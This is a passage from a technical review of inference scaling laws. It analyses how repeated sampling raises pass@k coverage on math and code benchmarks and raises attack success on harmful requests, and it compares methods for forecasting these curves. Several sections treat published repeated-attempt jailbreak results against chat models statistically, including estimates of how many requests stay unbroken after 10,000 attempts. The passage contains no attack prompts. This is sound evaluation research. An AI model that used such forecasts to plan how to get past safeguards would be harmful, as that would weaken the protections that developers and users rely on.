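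The average single-attempt success rate doesn't determine the exponent. Beta(1, 10) and Beta(0.4, 4) both have a mean of 9.1%. The failure rate after k attempts is 10/(10 + k) for Beta(1, 10), which is 9.1% after 100 attempts, 1.0% after 1,000 and 0.1% after 10,000. For Beta(0.4, 4), the rate after 10,000 attempts is 4.2%. Two models with equal single-attempt scores can therefore differ by a factor of more than 40 in the share of problems they leave unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

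The exponent depends on both the model and the benchmark, so training can change it. *Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail* (Levi, 2026) studies this in a linear model simple enough to solve analytically. In that model, a larger training set makes the failure rate fall faster with k, up to a limit set by how inherently unpredictable the hardest cases are. The practical rule is to put compute into training until the exponent stops rising, and then into more attempts. Levi found the same pattern in simulations and in two small tests on real data, one with images that people label inconsistently and one with math problems. In the linear model, the correct answer varies between attempts while the prediction stays fixed, which is the reverse of sampling from a language model. Levi argues that this difference changes the constants but not the exponent.

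### Problems that are impossible

The formulas so far assume that every problem has some chance of being solved. If a share z of the problems has p = 0, the failure rate cannot fall below z, so coverage cannot exceed 1 − z. A problem may have p = 0 because its answer key is wrong, its test is faulty or it requires something the model cannot do. The necessity theorem excludes such problems, and the formula that Brown and colleagues fitted cannot represent them.

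If some problems are impossible, the gap between coverage and its ceiling can still follow a power law, but an evaluator who doesn't know the ceiling will fit the wrong curve. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's problems are impossible and the per-attempt success rates of the other 95% follow Beta(0.4, 4). The failure rate is 15.1% after 1,000 attempts and 9.0% after 10,000. A power law through those two points has an exponent of 0.22 instead of 0.4. It predicts a failure rate of 3.2% after a million attempts, which is below the 5% minimum set by the impossible problems. The true rate is 5.6%.

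Because of the impossible problems in this example, the fitted exponent makes the solvable problems look harder than they are, and the extrapolation predicts more coverage than the model can ever reach.

### Curves that never get near full coverage

The theorems link the exponent of −log(coverage) to the difficulty distribution only where coverage is close to 100%. Feng and colleagues make the same point when they connect their formula to the jailbreaking fits of Hughes and colleagues. Several of the fitted curves, such as those for Pythia 70M and Gemini 1.5 Pro, end far below 100% coverage.

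The logarithm affects the slope well before the limit. The table gives each quantity's log-log slope over each tenfold increase in attempts for Beta(0.4, 4).

| Range of k | Slope of failure rate | Slope of −log(coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | −0.19 | −0.43 |
| 10 to 100 | −0.35 | −0.47 |
| 100 to 1,000 | −0.39 | −0.43 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | −0.40 | −0.41 |

The failure rate clearly curves at first, then settles at the true slope of −0.4. The plot of −log(coverage) looks almost straight from the first attempt, and a line fitted to all of it would have a slope of about −0.44. In this example, most of the straightness at small k comes from taking the logarithm, because the failure rate is not yet close to a power law.

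The slope also depends on the mean success rate. Beta(0.4, 400) has the same exponent of 0.4, but its mean success rate is only 0.1%. Between 1 and 10,000 attempts, its −log(coverage) falls with an average slope of −0.33. An evaluator comparing the two lines would conclude that the weaker model has a smaller exponent, although both distributions have the same exponent at success rates near zero. This could partly explain why the fitted exponents of the Pythia models rise with model size.

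At the smallest k, the Pythia fits are impossible for independent attempts. Two attempts can at most double the chance of success on any problem, so they can at most double coverage. The fitted constants for Pythia 70M give a coverage of 0.033% with one attempt and 0.090% with two, which is 2.7 times as much. Across the seven published Pythia fits, this ratio ranges from 2.3 to 3.2. The formula must therefore be wrong at small k, even if it summarizes the rest of the curve well. The theorems concern only large k, so this doesn't contradict them, but it is a reason not to treat the fitted b of a low-coverage model as a measurement of its hardest problems.

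### Earlier versions of the idea

Four months before Schaeffer and colleagues published their explanation, Levi's *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) derived a power law from a Beta distribution of difficulty and compared it with the curves of Brown and colleagues. Levi applies the Beta distribution to the *failure* probability of one attempt, so the second parameter, β, is the exponent b. Its fitted value was about 0.35. Levi also multiplies coverage by a constant that represents the highest coverage the language model can reach, so the gap between coverage and that maximum falls as a power law. Levi notes that the difficulty distribution could in principle be inferred from a measured coverage curve.

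The mathematics had appeared earlier in a theory of how machines learn from data. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, considers a learner that memorizes every item it sees and fails only on new ones. If item i comes up with probability θ_i, the expected error after n examples is

θ_1(1 − θ_1)^n + θ_2(1 − θ_2)^n + …

This is again a weighted average of exponentials, with the number of examples, n, in place of the number of attempts. Most of the error comes from items with a probability near 1/n, because the learner has usually seen the more common items and the less common ones rarely come up. Hutter shows that if the probability of the i-th most common item is proportional to i^(−(α+1)), as is roughly true of words in a text, the error falls as n^(−α/(1+α)). (Levi's summary of this result mistakenly gives the exponent as 1/(1 + α).) With a finite number of items, the error eventually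 falls exponentially, as it does for a benchmark whose hardest problem has p above zero.

Psychologists met the same problem when they studied how people improve with practice. For decades, their standard description was the "power law of practice", which says that the time to do a task falls as a power of the number of repetitions. In *The power law repealed* (2000), Heathcote, Brown and Mewhort argued that exponential curves describe individual learners better. According to *Power laws of learning and forgetting*, R. B. Anderson reconciled the two views in 2001 with simulations showing that averaging individual exponential curves can produce a power function. In *Refining the Law of Practice*, Evans, Brown and colleagues call the old law an artifact of averaging over participants.

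It is too harsh to call the benchmark curves an artifact, because coverage is an average by definition, and someone who wants to know how many problems a model will solve is asking about that average. The psychologists wanted to know how one person learns, and the average misled them about that. Averaging still affects the shape of the benchmark curve, which reflects the mix of problems as well as the model and so may change when the mix does.

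The curve's shape alone doesn't prove that a mix of difficulties causes it. Levi reproduced the same coverage curves with a second model, in which all problems are equally hard but each attempt adds less new information than the one before. Under this model, 10,000 attempts might be worth only about 200 independent ones. Novikov (2026) notes more generally in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* that different mechanisms produce learning curves with the same shape. A power law can come from a long tail of rare situations or from a learner whose ability to master new situations declines as it improves. Brown and colleagues drew each attempt afresh from the same prompt, which is evidence against Levi's second model for their data. Their results on each problem allow a more direct test, because a mix of difficulties requires widely different success rates and Levi's second model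 requires equal ones.

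## What the stored samples show problem by problem

Schaeffer and colleagues took success counts for each problem from the two 2024 experiments. One set covers seven Pythia models, with 10,000 attempts at each of 128 MATH problems. The other covers 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, with up to 10,000 text attempts against each of seven chat models: two versions each of Claude, GPT-4o and Gemini, plus Llama 3 8B Instruct.

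The problem-by-problem evidence comes from one math benchmark, one family of fairly weak models and one set of harmful requests. This is only part of the available data. The collection that Brown and colleagues released has 525 items and includes programming as well as math.

### Curves for single problems

Schaeffer and colleagues estimated pass@k for every problem and plotted −log(pass@k) against k on logarithmic axes. They report that each problem's curve falls exponentially, even for Llama 3 8B, whose average across problems does not follow a power law.

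When a problem is hard, −log(pass@k) starts to drop exponentially only after many attempts. With p = 0.1%, it is 6.9 at one attempt, 4.6 at 10, 2.4 at 100, 0.46 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 10,000. As long as k is far below 1/p, pass@k is about kp, and its logarithm changes slowly.

These curves are weak evidence that attempts are independent, because the estimator would produce nearly the same shape even if they weren't. It uses only the number of attempts and the number of successes. Two problems with 50 successes in 10,000 attempts get identical curves, even if all 50 successes on one of them came in the first 100 attempts. When k is small compared with the total number of attempts, the estimated failure rate is close to (1 − p)^k, where p is the measured share of successes, whatever process produced them.

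Near the end of the range, the estimator produces a different shape, again automatically. For a problem with one success in 10,000 attempts, the estimated failure rate is 1 − k/10,000, a straight line that reaches zero at k = 10,000. But a problem with a true p of one in 10,000 still has a 37% chance of being unsolved after 10,000 attempts.

For the math data, the better reason to believe the attempts are independent is still that each was a fresh draw from the same prompt. A test of independence would use the order of the attempts, such as by splitting the 10,000 attempts at a problem into 100 consecutive groups of 100 and checking whether the number of successes varies between groups more than expected by chance.

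### How much the success rates differ

The counts are much stronger evidence that problems differ in difficulty. If every MATH problem were equally hard for Pythia-160M and attempts were independent, each problem would average about 27 successes in 10,000 attempts, and the chance of a given problem having none would be about two in a trillion. Yet about 55 of the 128 problems had none. Levi's alternative model, in which problems are equally hard, could reproduce this only if attempts at the same problem depended strongly on one another.

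Success rates can be widely spread without having a power-law tail, which requires their density to rise as p^(b−1) near zero. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted smooth distributions to the measured rates and found that they matched well, but it is unclear which distribution they plotted. Their text describes a scaled Kumaraswamy distribution, while the caption of the figure showing the fits describes a scaled Beta-binomial. The 2025 version published at ICML, a machine learning conference, has the same mismatch.

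The two densities, for p between 0 and a maximum s, are

scaled Beta: proportional to p^(α−1) · (s − p)^(β−1)

scaled Kumaraswamy: proportional to p^(α−1) · (1 − (p/s)^α)^(β−1)

Both distributions are given a maximum s because their ordinary versions extend up to p = 1, while the highest measured rates were typically 10 to 100 times lower. Schaeffer and colleagues could not get good fits without it.

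Both distributions lead to a power law with exponent α in the limit of many attempts, so the mismatch doesn't undermine the theory. It could affect the numerical estimates, because the Kumaraswamy density approaches its limiting shape much more slowly. With α = 0.3, β = 5 and s = 0.1, the Beta density at p = 0.0001 is within 0.4% of its limiting power law, while the Kumaraswamy density is still 42% below its own. Around that point, the share of problems with success rates below x grows roughly as x^0.3 for the Beta and x^0.23 for the Kumaraswamy. Fitting both to the same counts could therefore give two different values of α. Halving the failures takes about 20 times as many attempts if the exponent is 0.23 and 10 times as many if it is 0.3.

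### The part of the tail nobody measured

In that example, p = 0.0001 is the lowest success rate at which 10,000 attempts would produce at least one success on average. When a problem has no successes, we can't tell from the counts whether it is very hard or impossible.

For the weaker models, the unsolved problems are a large part of the benchmark, at 43% for Pythia-160M and, going by the fitted curve, about three quarters for Pythia-70M. The data show only how many of these problems there are, so any estimate of their success rates comes from the fitted distribution. If Pythia-160M's 55 unsolved problems all had a success rate of one in 100,000, its coverage at 100,000 attempts would be about 84%, but if they were all impossible, it would stay at 57%. The power law fitted to the first 10,000 attempts gives 77%, and we can't determine from those attempts which figure is right.

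The number of problems also limits how precisely b can be estimated. Suppose that 40 of 128 problems have success rates below 0.001, and 20 of those are below 0.0001. The share halves when the threshold drops by a factor of ten, which corresponds to b = 0.30. Another benchmark from the same source, also with 40 problems below 0.001, could easily have 14 or 26 below 0.0001, which would give b = 0.46 or 0.19. That range includes nearly all the exponents published for the Pythia models and the jailbreaks.

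Comparisons between Pythia models are more reliable than this suggests, because all seven models attempted the same problems and an unusually hard selection would affect them all. The fitted exponent's steady rise with model size is therefore unlikely to be due only to which problems were chosen, though it may not hold on another benchmark.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimated each exponent in two ways, from the fitted difficulty distribution and from a straight line fitted to the average curve. The two estimates agree closely for the Pythia models, but both come from the same success counts. Their agreement therefore mainly shows that the fitted distribution describes those counts well, and it doesn't confirm the shape of the tail below one in 10,000.

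### Jailbreak attempts that stopped at the first success

The two estimates agree less well for jailbreaks. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that their phrase "independent attempts" is "not fully correct" for these data. Hughes and colleagues stopped sampling a request once an attempt succeeded, and drew attempts in batches of 60. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect this explains the weaker agreement, but call it a second-order correction that leaves their theorems and main figures unchanged.

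Stopping after a success is reasonable for the average curve, because the share of requests broken within the first k attempts is still a fair estimate of ASR@k.

Early stopping is a bigger problem for estimating the difficulty distribution. If sampling on a request stops at the first success, on attempt 1,000, the best estimate of p is 0.1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0025% to 0.37%, a factor of nearly 150. By contrast, a math problem with 100 successes in 10,000 attempts has an estimated p of 1%, with an interval of about 0.8% to 1.2%.

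Dividing successes by attempts also overestimates the success rate, because sampling always ends on a success unless it reaches the limit. If sampling stops after the first batch of 60 that contains a success, the average estimate is 1.4% for a request with a true p of 1%, 0.3% for a true p of 0.1%, and about 0.05% for a true p of 0.01%. The relative error is largest for the hardest requests, so a histogram of these estimates makes the left tail look thinner than it is.

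As a remedy, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest a Beta-negative-binomial distribution, which models the number of failures before a success, with a correction for the 10,000-attempt limit. This may not change the fit much, because a request with c successes in n attempts contributes the same factor, p^c · (1 − p)^(n−c), to the likelihood whether the number of attempts is fixed in advance or depends on the first success. A maximum-likelihood fit that uses each request's actual counts therefore gives the same answer under either rule. The remedy matters if the original fit treated every request as having the same number of attempts.

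### Why Llama 3 8B was an exception

Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the missing power law for Llama 3 8B to the lack of a heavy left tail, since all 159 requests succeeded within the 10,000 attempts. In their lay summary, they generalize that models and tasks without enough extremely hard problems do not follow the power law.

This fits the theory but is a weak test of it. Once every request has succeeded, the measured failure rate is zero, which is below any power law. This could happen even if the 159 requests came from a larger population with a power-law tail, as long as the tail was thin enough. If their success rates came from Beta(1, 10), which gives a power law with exponent 1, all 159 would succeed within 10,000 attempts about 85% of the time. With Beta(0.4, 4), about seven would typically still have no success after 10,000 attempts, and all would succeed in only about one in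 a thousand experiments. The Llama result is therefore good evidence against a tail as heavy as that of Beta(0.4, 4), but not against every power law.

The exception may also depend on what counts as a success. Hughes and colleagues reviewed the successes by hand and found that the Llama 3 curve flattened at large k. The most likely reason for the difference is that Schaeffer and colleagues counted the automatic grader's successes without checking them by hand. If so, reclassifying a handful of requests is enough to make a curve with no left tail appear to have a heavy one.

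### Where the hard problems come from

Schaeffer and colleagues suggest benchmark design and selective reporting as sources of the left tail. They say designers choose problems that vary in difficulty but leave out those that are too easy or too hard. This would explain why success rates vary widely, but leaving out problems that are too hard would cut off the left tail. The match between model and benchmark seems more important. On the same MATH problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached almost full coverage, while Pythia-160M reached 57%. With jailbreaks, the difficulty of a request depends heavily on each company's safety training, which the benchmark's designers don't control.

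Selective reporting is harder to rule out. Brown and colleagues reported exceptions to the power law, but the later problem-by-problem analysis covers only one of their five benchmarks, MATH. In a fair test, researchers would choose the benchmarks and models before seeing the curves.

A simple example shows how a power-law tail could arise without either. Suppose a model gets each difficult step of a solution right one time in ten. Half the problems have one such step, a quarter have two, an eighth have three, and so on. This gives the same mix of success rates as the earlier benchmark made of exponentials, with an exponent of log 2/log 10, or 0.30. A better model that gets each step right one time in five has an exponent of log 2/log 5, or 0.43, on the same problems. Real benchmarks may not be built this way, but the example shows how an exponent can depend on both the number of difficult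 steps in the benchmark's problems and the model's reliability at each step.

### More training data can steepen the curve

In Levi's linear model, where the exponent rises with the amount of training data and then levels off, problems can be hard for two reasons. The first is the task itself. An item's correct value varies from draw to draw, and an attempt succeeds if the draw lands within a small tolerance of the model's prediction, which happens less often when the values are widely scattered. The success rate is roughly proportional to √τ, where τ is the item's precision (the inverse of its variance, up to a constant). Levi chooses a distribution in which the share of items with precision below t is proportional to t^(β/2) for small t. The share with success rates below x is then proportional to x^β, and the failure rate after k attempts falls as k^(−β).

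The second source is the model's own error. If the prediction misses the average correct value by B, the success rate is multiplied by a further factor of exp(−B²τ/2σ²), where σ is a constant that sets the overall scatter. This penalty is worst for items with high precision τ, whose correct values cluster tightly away from the model's prediction. Such items are hard only because the model has not learned enough. Levi derives a second power law from them, with an exponent γ inversely proportional to the model's average squared error.

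At large k, the smaller exponent determines how steeply the curve falls, because the failures it describes disappear more slowly. For an undertrained model, that exponent is γ. More training data reduces the error and raises γ until it passes β. The curve's exponent is then β, which depends on the task, and additional training still lowers the failure rate but doesn't make the curve steeper.

In the test closest to ordinary language-model sampling, Levi trained Flan-T5-small on between 10 and 6,309 GSM8K solutions written by the much larger Flan-T5-XL. As predicted, the failure curve became steeper with more examples and then stopped steepening. A separate measure of the student's error fell only modestly and was unstable, because some answers are much larger numbers than others. In the other test, Levi trained only the last layer of an image classifier, using CIFAR-10H pictures that many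 people had labeled, and treated disagreement between the labelers as difficulty. This test showed the same pattern.

Levi conjectures that large language models behave the same way as their training grows. The Pythia exponents rise with model size, which is compatible with this conjecture but doesn't test it directly, because those models differ in size and not in the amount of training data. Low coverage may also explain part of the rise. Levi leaves open how the final exponent varies between models, and notes that a stronger model may in effect simplify the task and so change β itself.

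### Reinforcement learning can flatten it

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards seems to have the opposite effect. In this kind of training, a model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and the training makes successful outputs more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after this training in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For math they used Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B, mostly trained on GSM8K and MATH problems. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts and sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

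The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original "base" models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva math benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In one case, a trained model started nearly 30 points ahead but eventually fell behind. As training went on, average pass@1 rose and pass@256 fell.

Two hypothetical difficulty distributions show how such a crossover can happen. The base model's success rates follow Beta(0.5, 2), and the trained model's follow Beta(0.2, 0.3), which has more problems near both p = 0 and p = 1.

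| Attempts k | Base model's coverage | Trained model's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% |
| 10 | 61% | 63% |
| 100 | 87% | 76% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 85% |

The training doubled the single-attempt score and reduced the exponent from 0.5 to 0.2. A lower exponent is only one possible reason for the curves to cross, since they can also cross without a change in the exponent at very large k. But it matches the success rates reported by Yue and colleagues, who found that training made the model more reliable on problems the base model could already solve sometimes, without making new problems solvable.

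The training method may explain this. Most of these experiments used an algorithm called GRPO, which scores each attempt relative to other attempts at the same problem. If every attempt fails, they all get the same score, and the model learns nothing from that problem. With eight attempts at a problem with p = 0.1%, this happens more than 99% of the time. The model therefore learns almost nothing directly from the hardest problems, while training on the easier ones may still make its outputs less varied.

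Guessing explains some of the successes but probably not the base models' lead. Answers in AIME, a competition included in the comparison, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a thousand random guesses would have a 63% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems that the models had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the base model had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the trained model for 4 of 6. The researchers also found the crossover on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

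It is less clear whether the result reveals a limit of reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues blame current methods, and they suggest training at larger scale and letting models interact with an environment over many turns. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model* (2026) takes the opposing position in its title. A curriculum sets the order in which a model trains on problems, often starting with easier ones. This could help with missing rewards if practice on easier problems raises the success rate on hard ones enough for some attempts to succeed.

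The size of the effect also varies. The fine-tuned Qwen model that Milletarì and Kundu tested had lost almost all its advantage by 20 attempts, but it did not show the large reversal that Yue and colleagues saw with more attempts. By contrast, Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, could expand the set of problems a model solves, probably because the stronger model supplies solutions that the weaker one would almost never find by itself.

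### Using one model's exponent for another

An exponent fitted to one model is therefore a poor guide to another, even on the same benchmark. Suppose an evaluator combines Pythia 12B's fitted starting level on MATH, a = 4.113, with Pythia 70M's exponent. The forecast for 10,000 attempts is 50% coverage, compared with 87% from Pythia 12B's own fit. Using the exponent of the next-largest model, Pythia 6.9B, gives 85%, so the error can be small when the models are close in size.

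Models in the same family can still have different exponents. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have almost the same fitted starting level for text jailbreaks, 3.639 and 3.637, but their exponents are 0.395 and 0.492. After 10,000 attempts per request, 9% of requests remain unbroken on GPT-4o's fitted curve and 4% on GPT-4o mini's. An evaluator who used GPT-4o mini's exponent for GPT-4o would underestimate the share of unbroken requests by more than half.

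The same caution applies to a single model as it is trained further. Levi's results suggest that more training data can raise the model's exponent, and Yue and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning can lower its coverage at large k even as its first-attempt score improves. After either kind of training, an evaluator needs to count successes on each problem again, because the new average score isn't enough to tell how the left tail has changed.

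## Forecasting success on math and code from few samples

Measuring coverage at 1,000 attempts directly takes at least 1,000 attempts on every problem, or 128,000 for a benchmark of 128 problems. Forecasters hope to get nearly the same answer from 10 to 100 attempts per problem. Kazdan and colleagues consider an evaluator who has B attempts to divide among m problems and wants to predict coverage at k attempts per problem, where k is much larger than B/m. They ask how the evaluator should divide the attempts and what to fit to the results. With 10,000 attempts and 128 problems, B/m is about 78, so a forecast for any larger k is an extrapolation.

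### Extending a straight line

The simplest method uses only the average curve. The evaluator makes the same number of attempts at every problem and estimates coverage at several values of k. The 2024 studies fitted −log(coverage) = a·k^(−b), and taking the logarithm of both sides turns this into a straight line:

log(−log(coverage)) = log(a) − b·log(k)

Least squares gives a and b, and the evaluator reads the forecast off the extended line.

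Extrapolating from two points can work very well. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 66.9% of the MATH problems with 16 attempts each and 82.9% with 100. A line through those two points has an exponent of 0.416 and predicts 93.1% coverage at 1,000 attempts. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* reports a measured coverage of 93.3%. But both points are estimates from 10,000 attempts per problem, so they are much less noisy than estimates made on a small budget would be.

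Kazdan and colleagues object to regression for four reasons. One is that the points on the curve are not independent, because they all come from the same attempts. If a problem has one success in ten attempts, the estimate of pass@k is k/10 for every k from 1 to 10, so the ten points contain only one piece of information. This makes the fit look more certain than it is, though it doesn't bias the slope in a particular direction.

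Ordinary least squares also gives the points equal weight, although their variances differ. For 128 problems whose success rates follow Beta(0.4, 4), with 100 attempts at each, the standard error of the coverage estimate is about 1.1 percentage points at k = 1 and 3.9 points at k = 100. On the logarithmic scale of the 2024 fit, the error at k = 100, where the forecast starts, is still more than three times the error at k = 1.

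Another objection is that some curves don't follow a power law, such as the one for jailbreaking Llama 3 8B. Even if a curve eventually follows one, other terms can hide the true exponent at small k. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with a sum of two power laws but give no numbers. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9·k^(−0.7) + 0.05·k^(−0.2) for k of 10 or more.

| Attempts k | First term | Second term | True failure rate | Line through k = 10 and k = 100 |
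|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18.0% | 3.2% | 21.1% | 21.1% |
| 100 | 3.6% | 2.0% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.71% | 1.26% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.14% | 0.79% | 0.94% | 0.39% |
| 100,000 | 0.03% | 0.50% | 0.53% | 0.10% |

The second term overtakes the first at about 320 attempts. The line has an exponent of 0.58, but the true exponent at large k is 0.2. At 100,000 attempts, the forecast failure rate is a fifth of the true one.

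### Sorting problems into bins

Schaeffer and colleagues fit the difficulty distribution instead of the average curve. They first measure the share of attempts that succeed on each problem. They set the distribution's maximum to the highest share multiplied by (n + 1)/n for n attempts, so a highest share of 30% in 100 attempts gives a maximum of 30.3%. They then divide the range of success rates into bins, count the problems in each bin, and find the α and β that make a scaled Beta distribution most likely to produce those counts. The fitted α is the estimate of the exponent b.

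A problem with no successes has a measured success rate of zero, where the density of a Beta distribution with α below 1 is infinite, so an ordinary likelihood calculation fails. The bins avoid this because the probability of falling in a bin that starts at zero is finite.

The method's weakness is that it treats measured shares as true success rates. A problem with p = 2% has a 13% chance of no successes in 100 attempts, which would put it in the same lowest bin as problems that may be a thousand times harder. When Kazdan and colleagues simulated 100 attempts at each of 10,000 problems, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, the binned fit put too much weight near zero. They attribute this to bins that are wider at small values, but the logarithmic bins they describe would normally be narrower there, so the cause is less clear than the bias. They also object to the formula for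 the maximum, which comes from the theory of uniform distributions and lacks that justification for a scaled Beta.

### Fitting the counts directly

The Beta-binomial fit avoids both the bins and the measured shares. Kazdan and colleagues assume that success rates follow an ordinary Beta distribution from 0 to 1, and calculate how likely each count of successes would be. For a known p, the probability of s successes in n attempts is C(n, s)·p^s·(1 − p)^(n−s). Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

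P(s successes in n attempts) = C(n, s) · Be(s + α, n − s + β) / Be(α, β)

where Be(x, y) = Γ(x)Γ(y)/Γ(x + y). The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these probabilities over all problems, and a computer searches for the α and β that maximize it. The forecast of coverage then comes from the exact formula for a Beta distribution.

The table compares two distributions with the same mean success rate, 9.1%, to show what can be learned from the counts. For both, it gives the probability of each count in ten attempts and the coverage at 1,000 attempts.

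| | Beta(0.4, 4) | Beta(1, 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No successes in 10 | 59.3% | 50.0% |
| One success | 18.2% | 26.3% |
| Two successes | 9.6% | 13.2% |
| Three or more | 12.9% | 10.5% |
| Coverage at k = 1,000 | 89.4% | 99.0% |

With 128 problems and ten attempts at each, an evaluator would expect about 76 problems with no successes under Beta(0.4, 4) and 64 under Beta(1, 10). The difference of 12 is about twice the standard deviation of such a count, so ten attempts provide some information about the tail, but not much.

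Schaeffer and colleagues needed a maximum below 1 to get good fits. Kazdan and colleagues developed a maximum-likelihood method for estimating that maximum too, but found that including it did not improve predictions. These findings are compatible because a more flexible curve can fit the available data better without forecasting better.

Kazdan and colleagues' method handles the correlated points and unequal variances, because it uses each problem's count once and gives it the right weight. They present it as a remedy for all four of regression's flaws, but a Beta distribution has a single exponent, so it can't represent the sum of two power laws in the earlier example. If there are too few attempts to reveal the second term, a Beta fit will miss it, as the line did.

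### Spending attempts on the hardest problems

The Beta-binomial likelihood also allows the number of attempts to differ between problems. Kazdan and colleagues use this to give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far. They break ties by choosing the problem with the fewest attempts, and break any remaining ties at random.

The rule is to try every problem once, set aside the solved ones, and keep cycling through the rest until each has a success, which may never happen. Solved problems are set aside because telling a problem with p = 25% from one with p = 75% adds almost nothing to a forecast for 1,000 attempts, which will solve both.

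Kazdan and colleagues give an example of 100 problems, half with a 30% chance of success on each attempt and half impossible. Dividing 10,000 attempts equally gives each problem 100. Under the adaptive rule, the easy problems use only about 170 attempts in total to reach their first successes, which leaves almost 200 for each impossible one. They found that equal sampling overestimates coverage at 1,000 attempts because the fit doesn't separate impossible problems from merely hard ones. They also found that the adaptive rule approaches the true 50% faster.

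They also derive an ideal allocation for a simpler estimator, which puts each problem's measured success share into 1 − (1 − p)^k and averages the results. If the evaluator somehow knew every p in advance, the variance would be smallest with attempts in proportion to

√(p · (1 − p)^(2k−1))

This is largest at p = 1/(2k), or 0.05% for a forecast at 1,000 attempts. A problem with p = 1% should get about 1/3,000 as many attempts. A problem with p of one in a million should get about 1/14 as many, and an impossible problem should get none, because 1,000 attempts will almost certainly fail on either. The adaptive rule can't distinguish problems this hard from the ones that matter to the forecast, so it keeps sampling them. Even so, its allocation on jailbreak prompts was much closer to the ideal than equal sampling was.

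The rule helps most when a few problems are very hard and the rest are easy. Kazdan and colleagues simulated 64 problems with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. They used only 256 attempts in total to forecast results for 1,000 attempts, then measured the squared error of the forecasts. The table shows typical errors, calculated as the square roots of their average squared errors.

| Method | Equal sampling | Adaptive sampling |
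|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial fit | 0.4 percentage points | 0.2 points |
| Binned fit | 17 points | 5 points |

The Beta-binomial fit has an advantage here because an even spread between 0 and 1 is a Beta distribution, Beta(1, 1), so the fit's main assumption is exactly true. The adaptive rule also improves the binned fit, even though that fit was not designed for unequal numbers of attempts. But the rule makes little difference when most problems are hard, because the few easy ones free up hardly any attempts.

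### Recovering an exponent from simulated data

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their binned method on simulated data, where they knew the true exponent, b. They repeatedly drew samples with fewer problems and fewer attempts per problem, and estimated b from each sample with both the binned fit and a least-squares line based on the 2024 formula. They measured the relative error, which is the difference between the estimated and true exponents divided by the true one.

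The binned fit had about a tenth of the relative error of the line or, equivalently, needed 100 to 10,000 times less sampling to reach the same accuracy. It reportedly also did well when the simulated success rates came from a different family of distributions than the fitted one.

A more accurate exponent can improve a forecast substantially. Suppose success probabilities across problems follow a Beta(0.4, 4) distribution. The average failure rate is then 26.4% after 100 attempts and 4.2% after 10,000. A forecast for 10,000 attempts that starts from the correct rate at 100 gives 6.6% if the exponent is 25% too low, and 4.4% if it is 2.5% too low.

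A forecast depends on more than the exponent. If a fit puts twice the true share of problems at every success rate near zero, it gets the exponent right but predicts twice the true failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues scored only the exponent, so their test could not detect this error.

### Predicting coverage on real problems

Kazdan and colleagues tested forecasts of coverage on real data. Their math and code samples came from *Monkey Business*, Scaling Intelligence's public release of the data from "Large Language Monkeys". For CodeContests, it includes samples from two Gemma models and three versions of Llama 3. They also tested forecasts on jailbreak prompts.

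The researchers shuffled the stored attempts and gave each method between 10 and 10,000 of them in total. Regression and the binned fit received the same number for every problem, while the Beta-binomial fit received attempts chosen by the adaptive rule. They compared each forecast with coverage calculated from all 10,000 attempts per problem. They give the range of k as 10 to 1,000 in one place and 100 to 10,000 in another. The forecasts and the true values use the same problems, so the test measures the error from making too few attempts but not from testing too few problems.

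The Beta-binomial forecasts came closest to measured coverage for almost every model, budget and value of k. Their mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' for some models. Regression did worst, and its forecasts often exceeded 100%. The binned fit consistently underestimated coverage at large k, as it would if it put too much weight near zero.

This doesn't contradict the earlier success of the binned fit, because Schaeffer and colleagues tested how well it recovers an exponent from simulated data, not how well it predicts coverage on real problems, as Kazdan and colleagues did. Kazdan and colleagues also point out that the earlier work never used the method to forecast coverage beyond the available number of attempts. They added that step by calculating coverage from the fitted distribution.

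The test doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the Beta-binomial fit and how much from adaptive sampling, because only the new method had both. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit of adaptive sampling was hard to isolate on these datasets, and they rely on simulations to isolate it.

### The regression baseline was a different formula

The forecasts above 100% reveal a problem with the comparison. As Kazdan and colleagues print it, their regression is

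−log(coverage) = a·log(k) + c

which makes coverage itself a power of k:

coverage = e^(−c)·k^(−a)

Coverage rises with k, so the fitted a is negative and the formula grows without limit. The 2024 studies instead modeled −log(coverage) as a power of k, so their formula cannot exceed 100%. Kazdan and colleagues nevertheless attribute their regression to those studies.

The experiments must have used the equation as printed, without the logarithm, or something similar, so the omission is not just a misprint. The paper reports that its regression often predicted pass rates greater than 1, and that these were replaced with 1 before plotting and calculating errors. The 2024 formula could not have produced such forecasts.

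The two formulas give very different forecasts. The table shows both extrapolated from the same two measurements of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, at 16 and 100 attempts.

| Attempts k | Measured coverage | 2024 formula | Formula printed by Kazdan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66.9% | 66.9% | 66.9% |
| 100 | 82.9% | 82.9% | 82.9% |
| 1,000 | 93.3% | 93.1% | 109% |
| 10,000 | 98.4% | 97.3% | 142% |

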